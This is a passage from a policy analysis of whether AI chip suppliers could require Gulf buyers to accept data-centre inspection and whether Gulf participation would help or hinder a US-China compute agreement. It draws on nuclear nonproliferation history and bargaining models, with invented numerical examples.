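The UAE and Saudi Arabia compete for the same customers, which can push them towards joining. In the worked example, a state that sees a 90% chance of softer terms holds out, because waiting is worth 18.4 and joining 18. But if a neighbour has already joined, and customers worth 1 move to its data centres during the year of waiting, holding out is worth 17.4 and the state joins. Foreign customers can move fairly easily, and an American company that needs an uninterrupted supply of chips would prefer the country whose access nobody disputes.

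The same rivalry can set off a contest for concessions. Nordhaus illustrates this with three countries that share a gain of 300. They agree on 100 each, but two of them can then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and any such division is open to a better offer. He concludes that no agreement is stable if members can divide the gains as they like. He proposes a single common standard, in his case the carbon price.

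In the Gulf, Washington has been closer to the unstable version. It negotiates with each government separately and keeps many of the terms secret, and each deal gives the other governments terms to ask for. If Washington negotiated a verification condition this way, Riyadh could insist on any exemption that Abu Dhabi obtained for its armed forces, and Abu Dhabi could delay until it knew what Riyadh had been offered.

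Suppliers could largely prevent this by publishing one set of terms and reserving the reward for countries that join by a fixed date. In the example, a latecomer would then bear the full cost of inspection and receive no reward. Waiting would be worth only 13, against 18 for joining at once, even if the offer were certain to stay open. A clause used in trade treaties, which extends any concession made to one member to all the others, would also help. Suppliers would then lose more from each exemption they granted, and buyers would expect fewer exemptions.

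The Gulf states could also hold out together. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington research centre, told EnterpriseAM that the region will need to treat its AI investments as a shared project. A common position would remove the fear of losing customers to a neighbour and make a softer offer more likely. So far each government has built its own data centres and made its own deal with Washington.

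## Whether suppliers would keep to the condition

A Gulf government that expects softer terms next year has good reason to refuse inspection this year, so a condition works only if buyers believe the suppliers will keep to it. But China could sell chips without the condition, or the United States could drop it in exchange for something it wanted more. Suppliers did both in the nuclear trade, and political scientists have developed two theories about when suppliers keep to common terms.

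### Competition among sellers

Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of nuclear weapons largely to competition among the countries that sell nuclear technology. When many countries sell, each fears losing its customer to a rival, so all lower their prices and relax their terms. A buyer with ten suppliers that plays four against each other at a time can choose among 210 combinations. The buyer doesn't have to hold an auction, because a seller negotiating alone with it still knows that others want the order.

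Romania used this method in the 1960s and 1970s, when its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted to be able to build a bomb at short notice. It got a research reactor from Britain by playing the British off against the French. Canada then offered power reactors on such generous terms that the head of Canada's state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 a French company sold Romania hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. It charged less than an American competitor and asked for less intrusive inspections. Romania then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West, mainly because it feared suppliers would demand full-scope safeguards.

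Great powers can end this kind of competition by forming a cartel whose members all apply the same terms. Gheorghe expects the cartel to be strongest when one great power dominates the world, and weak when two or more compete intensely, because each then has reason to undermine the others. Her count of new nuclear-armed states fits this pattern. Seven emerged between 1945 and 1974, two more by 1990, and only North Korea after that.

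Ten cases in three periods are thin evidence, and Gheorghe overstates what the suppliers' cartel achieved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no full meeting for more than thirteen years after 1977, and Pakistan bought centrifuge parts during that time. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Market of Doom*, lists Iraq among the latecomers blocked by supplier discipline, yet Iraq bought much of its equipment from companies in the group's member countries.

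The small number of chip suppliers makes the condition easier to maintain. Gheorghe counts countries as suppliers, not companies, because a company needs its government's approval to export. By that count, Nvidia and AMD are one supplier, the United States. She notes that buyers cannot play suppliers off against each other when there is only one, a situation that has hardly ever occurred in the nuclear trade. The chip market is close to having a single supplier, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

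The rivalry between the United States and China makes the condition harder to maintain. If Gheorghe is right, the two will struggle to keep a common rule once China has chips to spare, so the condition would weaken as Huawei's exports grew. Huawei is still a weak competitor, but its bid to supply Egypt with about 2,000 chips was enough for the State Department to start assembling a rival offer.

Gheorghe makes a similar argument about Saudi Arabia's plans for nuclear power. She expected that if the United States or Russia demanded strict terms, Riyadh could turn to China, and the two suppliers would then probably loosen those terms to keep the sale. China can build a reactor in Saudi Arabia, but as of 2026 it cannot supply enough chips to fill a data centre there.

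A Gulf buyer has also reopened a deal before. The UAE gave up its right to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel to get American nuclear technology. In 2015, after a deal with the great powers let Iran keep its enrichment programme, the UAE announced that it no longer felt bound by that commitment.

### Collusion between rivals

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), are more hopeful about cooperation between rivals. Their game-theoretic model combines two common views of the NPT, that it is a bargain most countries find worthwhile and that it is a cartel of the strong. In their account, the superpowers had to work together to coerce a few countries that wanted the bomb, and could do this only because most other countries complied willingly. The superpowers tried because they had seen allies acquire nuclear weapons and become harder to control.

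The superpowers also needed each other. According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews that covers the article, they colluded partly to share the cost of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two suppliers each gain 3 a year if both refuse to sell to countries that reject inspection. If one sells while the other refuses, the seller gains 5. If both sell, each gains 1. A supplier that breaks the agreement therefore gets 5 once and then 1 a year, because the other stops refusing too. Let δ be the weight a supplier gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is better when

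3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5

If the other supplier takes two years to notice the sale, δ must be at least 0.71. Hidden sales therefore make collusion harder, and a few thousand chips are much easier to hide than a reactor.

History gives the theory some support. Hibbs recounts in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that Washington and Moscow had an understanding to keep their politics out of the group. Each watched its own clients. The Soviet Union worried about East Germany, Cuba and North Korea, and the United States about West Germany, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The two powers also shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme. Moscow cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in lots just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which the suppliers' controls applied.

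An AI compute agreement would meet one of Coe and Vaynman's requirements fairly easily, because most countries have no large AI data centres and would give up little by accepting inspection. Suppliers would face only a few reluctant buyers. But neither the United States nor China has yet had an ally use advanced AI to defy it, so they lack the experience that brought the United States and the Soviet Union together in the 1960s.

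The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, doubts that troublesome allies were the main reason the superpowers cooperated. He thinks they cooperated because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and each could destroy the other. If Nuti is right, the prospects for a chip cartel are worse. While the United States has a near-monopoly, it can impose a condition without China and has little reason to ask for its help. If China caught up, the United States would have a reason to cooperate, but the Gulf states would also have a real second supplier. Macdonald, another reviewer, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had, and the article does not answer that question.

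### Whose agreement the condition needs

BIS could add a verification condition to its rules without asking any other government, because those rules already cover almost every advanced chip made outside China. Others could still weaken the condition.

| | Must it agree before Washington can act? | How it could weaken the condition |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | No | Overturn the rule, or decline to make it permanent |
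| Nvidia and AMD | No | Lobby for exemptions, or check customers carelessly |
| American cloud companies | No | Win an exemption for their own Gulf sites |
| Taiwan and South Korea | No | Very little, because their chips and memory reach the Gulf through American designers |
| Japan and the Netherlands | No | Sell China more of the equipment its chipmakers need |
| China | Only for Huawei's sales | Supply buyers that refuse inspection |

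Under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight, chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries can count as authorized. A Saudi company that tried to avoid the condition by designing its own chip and ordering it from TSMC would therefore need American permission. An Emirati company might not, since BIS moved the UAE into one of the favoured groups in July.

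*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" and argues that only a small group of countries would need to participate actively. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company carries out many of the steps in making advanced chips. The paper also argues that producer countries would not want to supply a "compute haven" whose unregulated companies could undercut their own. That gives allies a good reason to support a condition on the Gulf, even if they stopped worrying about China. The paper attributes their present cooperation on export controls to concern about Chinese capabilities and to alliance politics, neither of which would much help an agreement that included China.

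### Nvidia, AMD and the American cloud companies

Refusing a Gulf customer would cost Nvidia almost nothing while other customers are waiting to buy the chips at the same price. The first 1 GW of Stargate UAE would use about 430,000 Blackwells (1.5 million H100-equivalents), or about 6% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Humain's stated need, spread over four years, is about 1.5% of that output a year. The Gulf orders would matter much more in a slump, and Nvidia would then have a stronger reason to ask Washington for leniency.

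Nvidia usually argues for looser export rules. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), which relays a report in The National, reports that both Democrats and Republicans had criticised Jensen Huang for wanting to ease the limits on chip sales to China. But Nvidia has also agreed to track chips and visit customers' sites when this helped it keep selling. It would probably accept an inspection condition that kept the Gulf market open to it and oppose one it expected to drive buyers away.

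AMD is much smaller than Nvidia, so its planned joint venture of up to 1 GW with Humain matters more to it. If the condition appeared only in sales contracts, AMD could win orders by requiring less inspection than Nvidia, and the two companies would start to compete in the way Gheorghe describes countries competing. A BIS rule that applied to both would prevent this.

American cloud companies are more likely to want an exemption, and a large one would defeat the purpose of inspection. Two thirds of the chips that Washington approved for Qatar in November 2026 will go to data centres that American companies own. In the UAE, eight American companies import chips without a licence. If inspectors could enter only locally owned sites, these companies would gain an advantage over G42 with customers that value secrecy. They could argue that they already answer to American law and that foreign inspectors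 would put their customers' data at risk. But an AI compute agreement would cover their data centres at home, so the case for exempting those in Doha is weak.

Suppliers must already report every month in return for their exemption in the five countries BIS added in November, as the law firm Katten notes in its summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sending a similar report to a treaty body would be a modest next step, but letting inspectors check what the chips are doing would meet much more resistance.

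### The allied governments

South Korea would lose very little from an inspection condition on chips for the Gulf. SK Hynix and Samsung sell their fast memory to Nvidia and AMD, which could use it in chips for other buyers. The two Korean companies also need American permission for some of the equipment in their large memory factories in China, which gives Seoul another reason not to resist a rule that matters to Washington.

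Japan and the Netherlands matter mainly because of what they sell to China. In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of the sales of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and more than 40% of those of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment. Both governments restricted exports of advanced equipment to China in 2023, after the United States had done so and pressed them to follow. These controls help to keep Huawei's output small, and so help to keep the Gulf states dependent on American chips. If China joined an agreement as a partner, it would probably ask for the controls to be eased, and equipment makers would have good reason to support the request. Easing the controls would increase the number of chips that Huawei could later offer to a state that refused inspection.

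Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to refuse. Its government put Huawei and SMIC on a list of restricted buyers in 2025. The difficulty is that inspectors would want TSMC's production records, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would object to a treaty that the island signed as a state. The IAEA has worked around the same problem for decades by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A compute agreement could copy this arrangement if Beijing tolerated it.

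### The American record

Washington has shown that it can make a close partner wait. It agreed on a framework with the UAE in May 2025 but held up licences that autumn, and the Emirates did not receive the first of the Nvidia chips they had sought until June 2026. Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, although the industry had objected to earlier controls, and threatened to penalise countries that tolerated evasion.

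The 2025 delay is weaker evidence than it looks because Washington was waiting for Emirati investment. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the licences that allowed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, to supply the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The November rule was about Chinese customers, and BIS presumes approval for most other sales to the Gulf. A week after releasing the rule, Washington announced the approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar.

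The administration has a case for mixing security with money and defence. The Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it wanted to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack", and that its Middle East agreements had done this. If Gulf data centres run on American chips and software, Washington keeps some influence over them, which it would lose if the buyers turned to Huawei. According to Gheorghe, great powers did the same with reactors when they could not form a cartel, selling the technology themselves so that they could shape the terms. The matching investment also helps security because it adds computing power in the United States whenever the Emirates add some at home.

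The UAE's better export status can be defended in a similar way. BIS justified it partly by the country's role in the war with Iran, and a government that has taken such risks alongside the United States may well be less likely to pass American chips to China. The UAE also has US investments to protect, worth more than $1 trillion according to a Commerce Department figure reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

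Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft rule of March 2026 could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI data centres more secure. But he thought its licence requirements were too broad, which raised the concern that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security", as The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported. According to the same draft, Washington had already required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. A treaty duty could build on such assurances, provided they concern security and Washington intends to enforce them.

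American enforcement against suspected smuggling has been uneven. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Treasury and several other agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that they suspected of smuggling American technology to China. The suspicion remains unproven. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why his department had not acted on a classified warning it received about the company in May. Trump defended Lutnick. If the agencies cannot agree on how to treat a suspected smuggler, a Gulf government may doubt that they would agree to cut off a large customer for blocking an inspector.

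Washington has relaxed even the control it cares about most, its limits on chip sales to China, in exchange for revenue. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Security requirements were still holding up the shipments in March 2026, so Washington had not dropped all its conditions.

The administration's reasons for selling to the UAE make sense, but they do less to explain why it let G42 and the Emirati armed forces receive chips without a licence or any published security standard. A buyer that has won this treatment through investment and military help can reasonably expect those contributions to excuse it from inspection too.

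The United States made a similar exchange with Pakistan. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, acknowledged that Pakistan's nuclear programme had been the big problem between the two countries and said, "we will now set that aside for the time being." The historian Hal Brands quotes him in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work the forum reviews, argue that Washington never fully dropped its objections and kept pressing Pakistan to hide its programme and not to test.

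Congress brought the condition back in 1985, making aid depend on a yearly certificate from the president that Pakistan had no nuclear device. President Reagan and then President Bush signed the certificate while the war in Afghanistan lasted. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, Bush refused and the aid stopped, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. A statute therefore protects the condition better than a BIS rule, which the next administration can repeal, but a president who can sign a waiver or certificate can still delay the statute's effect for years.

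Judging by this record, the United States would probably hold to a verification condition against a Gulf government it did not urgently need. But in late 2026 it needs the UAE, and to a lesser degree Saudi Arabia, because of Iran. The best reason to expect it to be firmer is that none of these episodes involved a treaty that also limited American companies. If the United States had accepted limits on its own data centres, it would have a direct interest in stopping its competitors from training larger models in Abu Dhabi.

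### China as a second supplier

China could apply the same condition to Huawei. The country has had a general export control law since 2020 and already makes foreign buyers of some rare earths say what they will use them for. Beijing would also give up little business for now, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has no plans for a full expansion abroad.

In return, China would gain a say in the inspection of data centres that OpenAI and other American companies use. Without a condition on the Gulf, American companies could get around a domestic limit on training by moving large runs to Abu Dhabi, and China would have no way to check. Beijing would also want Washington to stop treating the use of Ascend chips as a probable breach of American law, since it could hardly be asked to police sales that Washington considers illegal.

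China might refuse the condition mainly because suppliers with weaker chips compete by offering easier terms. If a buyer has to accept the same inspection from either seller, it will choose the better chip, which for most purposes is Nvidia's. Freedom from inspection may be the most attractive thing Huawei can offer. Beijing supports a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and it might not want to give up this advantage just as Huawei begins to have chips to sell.

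China would also be enforcing the rules of a trade that partly excludes it, because the United States will not sell it Blackwell chips. The Soviet Union, by contrast, made its own reactors and fuel in the 1970s and joined the suppliers' group as an equal. It had also learned from the mistake of helping China's nuclear programme. Hibbs notes that Moscow began helping in 1955, became alarmed by Mao Zedong's ambitions and cancelled the cooperation in 1961, three years before the first Chinese test. China has had no such experience with a country it has supplied with AI.

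China's conduct in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is not encouraging either. Besides selling reactors to Pakistan, it has used the group's consensus rule to bargain over other matters. By 2015 it was refusing to support American efforts to bring India into the group as long as the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports. A Chinese promise on chips might come with similar demands, probably about American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment.

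Beijing would find it easier to accept a condition with a high threshold. The chips Huawei offered Egypt come to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a rule that started at several thousand would not affect orders of that size. The United States could accept such a rule if the treaty limited only very large training runs. However, a buyer could get around the rule by placing several small orders, unless the threshold applied to all the chips the country owned.

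Malaysia may give the first indication of what Beijing would do. Its government has been considering Huawei's chips for a national AI project, and in November its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Beijing would lose almost nothing by making the same disclosure a term of any Huawei sale, but it has not publicly asked for this.

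## Whether a third party makes a US-China agreement easier

China has little reason to make inspection a condition of Huawei's sales unless it gets something from Washington in return, so a shared inspection condition depends on a US-China deal. The Gulf governments could make that deal harder to reach by adding their own demands, or easier by allowing inspection of computing that would otherwise fall outside its limits.

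### What changes when a party joins

In negotiation theory, the zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of parties as something negotiators can change. Adding a party, like adding an issue, can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy this zone.

One of his examples, shown here with invented numbers, is the sale of a risky business. The owner expects the business to bring in 100 but would sell for 90 to avoid the risk. The only buyer dislikes risk twice as much and will pay at most 80, so there is no sale. Bringing in three equal partners makes the sale possible because it cuts the discount for risk from 20 to 5, so the group can pay 95.

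A Gulf state signing a compute agreement would help in the same way if the obstacle were computing outside the agreement's limits, but not if the obstacle is that the US and China distrust each other's data centres.

Sebenius also warns that complexity and the time and effort of negotiating can cancel the gain. In a 1991 article quoted in *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), a blog post, he listed four features that made the UN talks on the law of the sea so long. Almost every country took part, they tried to decide by consensus, the agenda covered everything, and the result had to be a single package. The talks ran from 1973 to 1982, and the United States then rejected the treaty over its rules for deep seabed mining. It has still not joined, although a 1994 agreement rewrote those rules. The UN process that China prefers for AI would also involve almost every country from the start.

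Northeastern University's *How climate talks can be more successful* describes a simulation in which players propose emission cuts, see what the others offer, and adjust until they agree or give up. Agreement was more likely with few players, with a mix of large and small emitters, and when each player saw failure as a serious threat. The model leaves out national politics and enforcement. The results support keeping the group small, but also give some support to including a few smaller countries.

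### Why a lasting agreement takes longer to reach

Even two parties can take years to agree. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains why with a model of two states that want to cooperate but prefer different versions of the deal. Each holds out, though both are worse off without an agreement, until one accepts the other's version. Once the deal is in force, either can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

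Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but slower to negotiate. A state that cares about the distant future is less tempted to cheat, because it would lose many years of future cooperation. It also holds out longer for better terms, because it would enjoy them for many years and minds the delay less.

The table applies Fearon's formulas to invented numbers. Cooperation is worth 0.75 a year to the state that gets its preferred deal and 0.25 to the other. Each state loses 1 a year when there is no agreement, and a state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side notices.

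| Yearly discount on future gains | Longest time cheating can go unnoticed before the deal fails | Average time to agree, if neither state gives way at once |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 10.8 years | 4 years |

The middle column shows the value of inspection. If inspectors find cheating within months, even impatient governments can keep an agreement, and they also reach one sooner.

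In Fearon's model, states hold out for less time when the gains will last only a few years, which is a reason to limit the agreement's duration. Washington and Beijing already negotiate this way on trade, and extended their tariff truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A five-year compute agreement would probably be easier to conclude than a permanent one, but buyers would have to keep their chips open to inspection after it expired. The model allows only two possible deals, though, and Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer when states can offer compromises in between.

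He also expects governments that doubt they can enforce a deal to settle for vague promises or not bargain seriously. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions fits this description. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, Gulf participation is not what is currently holding up a compute agreement.

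A Gulf state could later become an obstacle to a US-China agreement. In Fearon's model, the state that loses least while there is no agreement has the most bargaining power. A Gulf state that kept receiving chips during the talks would lose almost nothing from delay, so it could hold out longer than its size suggests.

### How Gulf participation raises the cost

The Gulf states would bring demands unrelated to limits on training, such as lasting approval for G42 and better export status for Saudi Arabia. If the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all joined, the talks would involve five governments and ten bilateral relationships, each with its own disputes, instead of one. Washington controls most of what the Gulf states want, so it would have to make most of the concessions, while Beijing would share the benefit.

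The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how much power a holdout can have. Its negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, which let India block the text in 1996. Australia and other supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. But the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. A compute agreement that could not enter into force without the UAE's ratification would give Abu Dhabi the same power.

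The Gulf states would add few sites to an agreement, but those sites would be hard to inspect because they hold American models and because the Emiratis plan to scatter or bury data halls. Negotiators would have to settle which inspectors could enter and what they could see before knowing whether the rules worked in simpler buildings.

Beijing would have reason to suspect that much Gulf computing serves the United States, since American companies will own or rent a large part of it. If the agreement gave each country a quota, Beijing could see Gulf quotas as extra American capacity. Negotiators could instead count chips against the quota of the country whose companies use them. Abu Dhabi would then have less control over what it built, and Washington would have to fit Stargate UAE within its own quota.

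Leaving an ally out can therefore help. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* describes how the United States deliberately excluded Israel from its 1990 coalition against Iraq because Arab states might otherwise have refused to join. Israel cooperated without formal membership. Similarly, the Gulf states could follow a compute agreement's rules through their purchase terms without joining the talks.

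### What Gulf governments could contribute

Inspections in the Gulf would help a US-China agreement most by reducing the amount of computing that inspectors can't reach. That would ease Beijing's worry that American companies could move their training to Abu Dhabi, and Washington's worry about Chinese companies renting computing there.

Gulf governments could also help with the incident channel that the US and China are setting up. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. An agent running in an Emirati data centre could cause such an incident in China, and Washington might depend on the operator to learn of it. Joining the reporting system would be a much smaller concession for the UAE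 than opening its servers to inspection, and would give both powers some practice working with a Gulf host.

The Gulf states could also contribute money. The IAEA inspects nuclear material around the world on a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year. That is about 1% of what Humain's 400,000 chips would cost, so one Gulf fund could easily pay for an AI inspectorate. The Emirates already host the International Renewable Energy Agency, which settled in Abu Dhabi after the government offered premises and funding. But a treaty body that depended on Gulf money would find it harder to report a Gulf violation, so compulsory contributions from all members, as at the IAEA, would be safer.

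Gulf governments have also hosted or mediated talks between rivals. The United States and the Taliban signed their 2020 agreement in Doha, Oman has carried messages between Washington and Tehran, and American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in 2025. The UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine.

Zartman and Touval (1985) studied eight cases of international mediation and found that mediators step in because they have an interest in the conflict or its outcome. The parties accept them, even if they are not neutral, because they can help produce an attractive result. A mediator can carry messages, propose terms, or use its own resources to change what the parties stand to gain. In one of the cases, Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981, and its central bank held Iranian money in escrow until the American hostages were free.

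By this standard, the UAE's closeness to Washington would not disqualify it as a third party. It could change what the US and China gain from an agreement by promising to open its own data centres to inspection if both signed. Saudi Arabia or Qatar could do the same on a smaller scale, and a Gulf site with both American and Chinese chips might one day be a place to test inspection methods.

The Gulf states have less to offer as hosts. American and Chinese leaders held meetings in Washington and Shenzhen within two months in 2026, and they do not need an intermediary to arrange one. The war has also made Gulf cities less convenient places to meet, and China may think the UAE chose a side by taking part in the American campaign against Iran. Zartman and Touval's finding suggests that Beijing could still accept the UAE's help if it expected Abu Dhabi to get something from Washington that Beijing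 could not, but there is little sign of that so far.

### When inclusion pays

An invented example shows how the benefits and drawbacks depend on the Gulf's share of the world's AI computing. An agreement would give each of two powers a gain of 12, minus 1 for every percentage point of that computing that stayed outside it. Neither would sign if more than 10% stayed outside, because its advisers would then expect the limit to fail. Countries other than the two powers and the Gulf states hold 6% and stay outside whatever happens.

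Bringing in a Gulf state would cost the two powers a combined 2 units for delay and extra inspection, plus any side payment. The Gulf state would want at least 1 unit, plus another unit for each percentage point of its computing that it opened to inspection.

Suppose the Gulf state holds 4% of the world's computing. If it stays out of the agreement, 10% of the world's computing is not covered, and the United States and China gain 2 each, or 4 together. If it joins, only 6% is not covered, and they gain 6 each. Together they then have 12 − 2 = 10 before any side payment, which is 6 more than they would have without the Gulf state. They can therefore pay up to 6 to bring it in, and it would accept 5.

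| Gulf share of world computing | The powers' joint gain without the Gulf state | Most they would pay | Least the Gulf state would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 2 | Agreement without it |
| 2% | 8 | 2 | 3 | Agreement without it |
| 4% | 4 | 6 | 5 | Agreement with it |
| 5% | 0 (no agreement) | 10 | 6 | Agreement with it |
| 8% | 0 (no agreement) | 10 | 9 | Agreement with it |
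| 10% | 0 (no agreement) | 10 | 11 | No agreement |

Including a Gulf state is worthwhile for the US and China when its share is between 3% and 9%. Ignoring a state with a smaller share costs less than including it, and including one with a larger share costs more than the whole agreement is worth. Once the share passes 4%, no agreement is possible without the Gulf state, so the most the two powers would pay to include it jumps from 6 to 10. A government with a share just above 4% could demand nearly all of the gain.

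The result also depends on who pays. If Washington paid the whole side payment and half of the other costs, it could offer at most 3 to a state with a 4% share, which wants 5, and at most 5 to a state with a 5% share, which wants 6. Including the state would not be worthwhile for Washington alone at any share, so Beijing would have to contribute, perhaps by conceding on another issue in the talks.

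A supply condition changes the calculation more than money does. If refusing inspection would cost the Gulf state new chips worth 1 for each percentage point it holds, it would accept a payment of 1 whatever percentage it holds. The two powers together would then gain from including any state with more than 1.5%, and Washington could afford to pay alone from 2% upwards. This assumes that suppliers would carry out the threat at no cost to themselves. Above 4% that is harder to believe, because they would be refusing sales to protect an agreement that was not yet in force.

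Nobody has published a reliable figure for the Gulf's share of the world's installed computing. Washington approved 370,000 chips for G42, Humain and Qatar, or about 1.26 million H100-equivalents if all are GB300s. That is about 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia and Huawei to produce in 2026. These chips' share of installed computing must be lower, since many have yet to arrive and the comparison omits other years and other chip designers. The 370,000 excludes chips that enter the UAE without a licence or under Microsoft's own licences.

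About 200,000 of the 370,000 chips will belong to American companies, which Washington could bind through US law, although inspectors would still need Qatar's consent to enter the buildings. The other 170,000 equal about 2.4% of the year's production. For now, the United States and China could probably reach an agreement without the Gulf states if they wanted one. The case for including the Gulf states is based on what they plan to build. The full 5 GW campus in the Emirates would hold about 7 million H100-equivalents, nearly a third of the two companies' output in 2026, though world production will be much larger by the time the campus is finished.

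### Three orders of events

If the Gulf states took part from the start, they could shape the rules they would have to follow, and would find it harder to call those rules unfair later. They would also have reason to ask for exemptions for military computing and for a high limit on training. India, Japan and France could demand seats on the same grounds, and the talks would start to become long and crowded, like those on the law of the sea. Chips would keep arriving in the Gulf during the talks, so suppliers would have less to withhold with each month of delay.

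Washington could instead impose the condition before it has any agreement with Beijing, by making buyers promise to admit inspectors from any future treaty body that the United States itself accepts. The advantage of acting now is that most Gulf data centres are still empty and G42's approval is up for decision in April 2027. The promise would also give Washington something to offer Beijing.

But the Gulf buyer would be agreeing to rules that nobody had written, and China would have no duty to make Huawei follow them. Canada and the United States had a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they required full inspection before other nuclear exporters did. Washington might also use up goodwill in the Gulf to secure a promise with no immediate use.

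Economic theory gives a reason to settle with Beijing first. Reisinger and Münster's *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* models one negotiator who deals with two parties in turn, where each deal affects the party left out. The total gain is highest when the negotiator starts with the stronger party, but if each deal benefits the other party, the negotiator often prefers the less efficient order. A Chinese limit on dangerous training would benefit the Gulf states, so the model suggests that Washington might be tempted to start with the easier partners in the Gulf. The model is abstract, and a treaty differs from a contract in many ways, but Washington has already concluded several chip deals in the Gulf and none on computing limits with China.

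If the United States and China agreed first and their suppliers then made inspection a condition of supply, no Gulf government could veto the agreement. Each would face the choice described earlier between joining and holding out, and its chip supply would depend on that choice. A government that refused could keep itself out but could not reopen the terms. Falkner (2015) argues that small clubs of countries give great powers a better setting for bargaining over climate change and can restore legitimacy to a stalled global process.

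The drafting of the NPT roughly followed this order. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on safeguards left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments could not block the text but obtained changes to it, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful technology, a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. India, which had taken part in the talks, refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

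Gulf governments could also resent rules written in Washington and Beijing. They would probably sign rather than refuse openly, but they could then delay inspectors' visas, classify data centre halls as military, or slow their investments in the United States. In Fearon's model, a weak state accepts lopsided terms because having no agreement would be worse for it. A Gulf state would have less reason to comply once its data centres were full, because it would then lose less if the agreement ended.

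The two powers could reduce the resentment without giving up control of the text. They could publish a draft and take comments for a fixed period, as happened with the NPT, and apply the same checks to their own data centres. They could also limit the agreement to about five years and give the countries that had joined a vote on renewing it. A government that expects a vote has some reason to build a good record with the inspectors. The vote would bring back the holdout problem, but by then the inspectors would have several years of experience and the Gulf states would have more to lose if the agreement lapsed.

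This order works only while the Gulf share stays below the level at which the United States and China would refuse to sign without the Gulf states. If the Emirati and Saudi plans succeed and a US-China agreement is still years away, the Gulf governments could block an agreement without taking part in the talks. Washington could guard against that by combining two of the approaches, obtaining a general promise of inspection with each new delivery now and leaving the detailed rules until it has agreed on them with Beijing.
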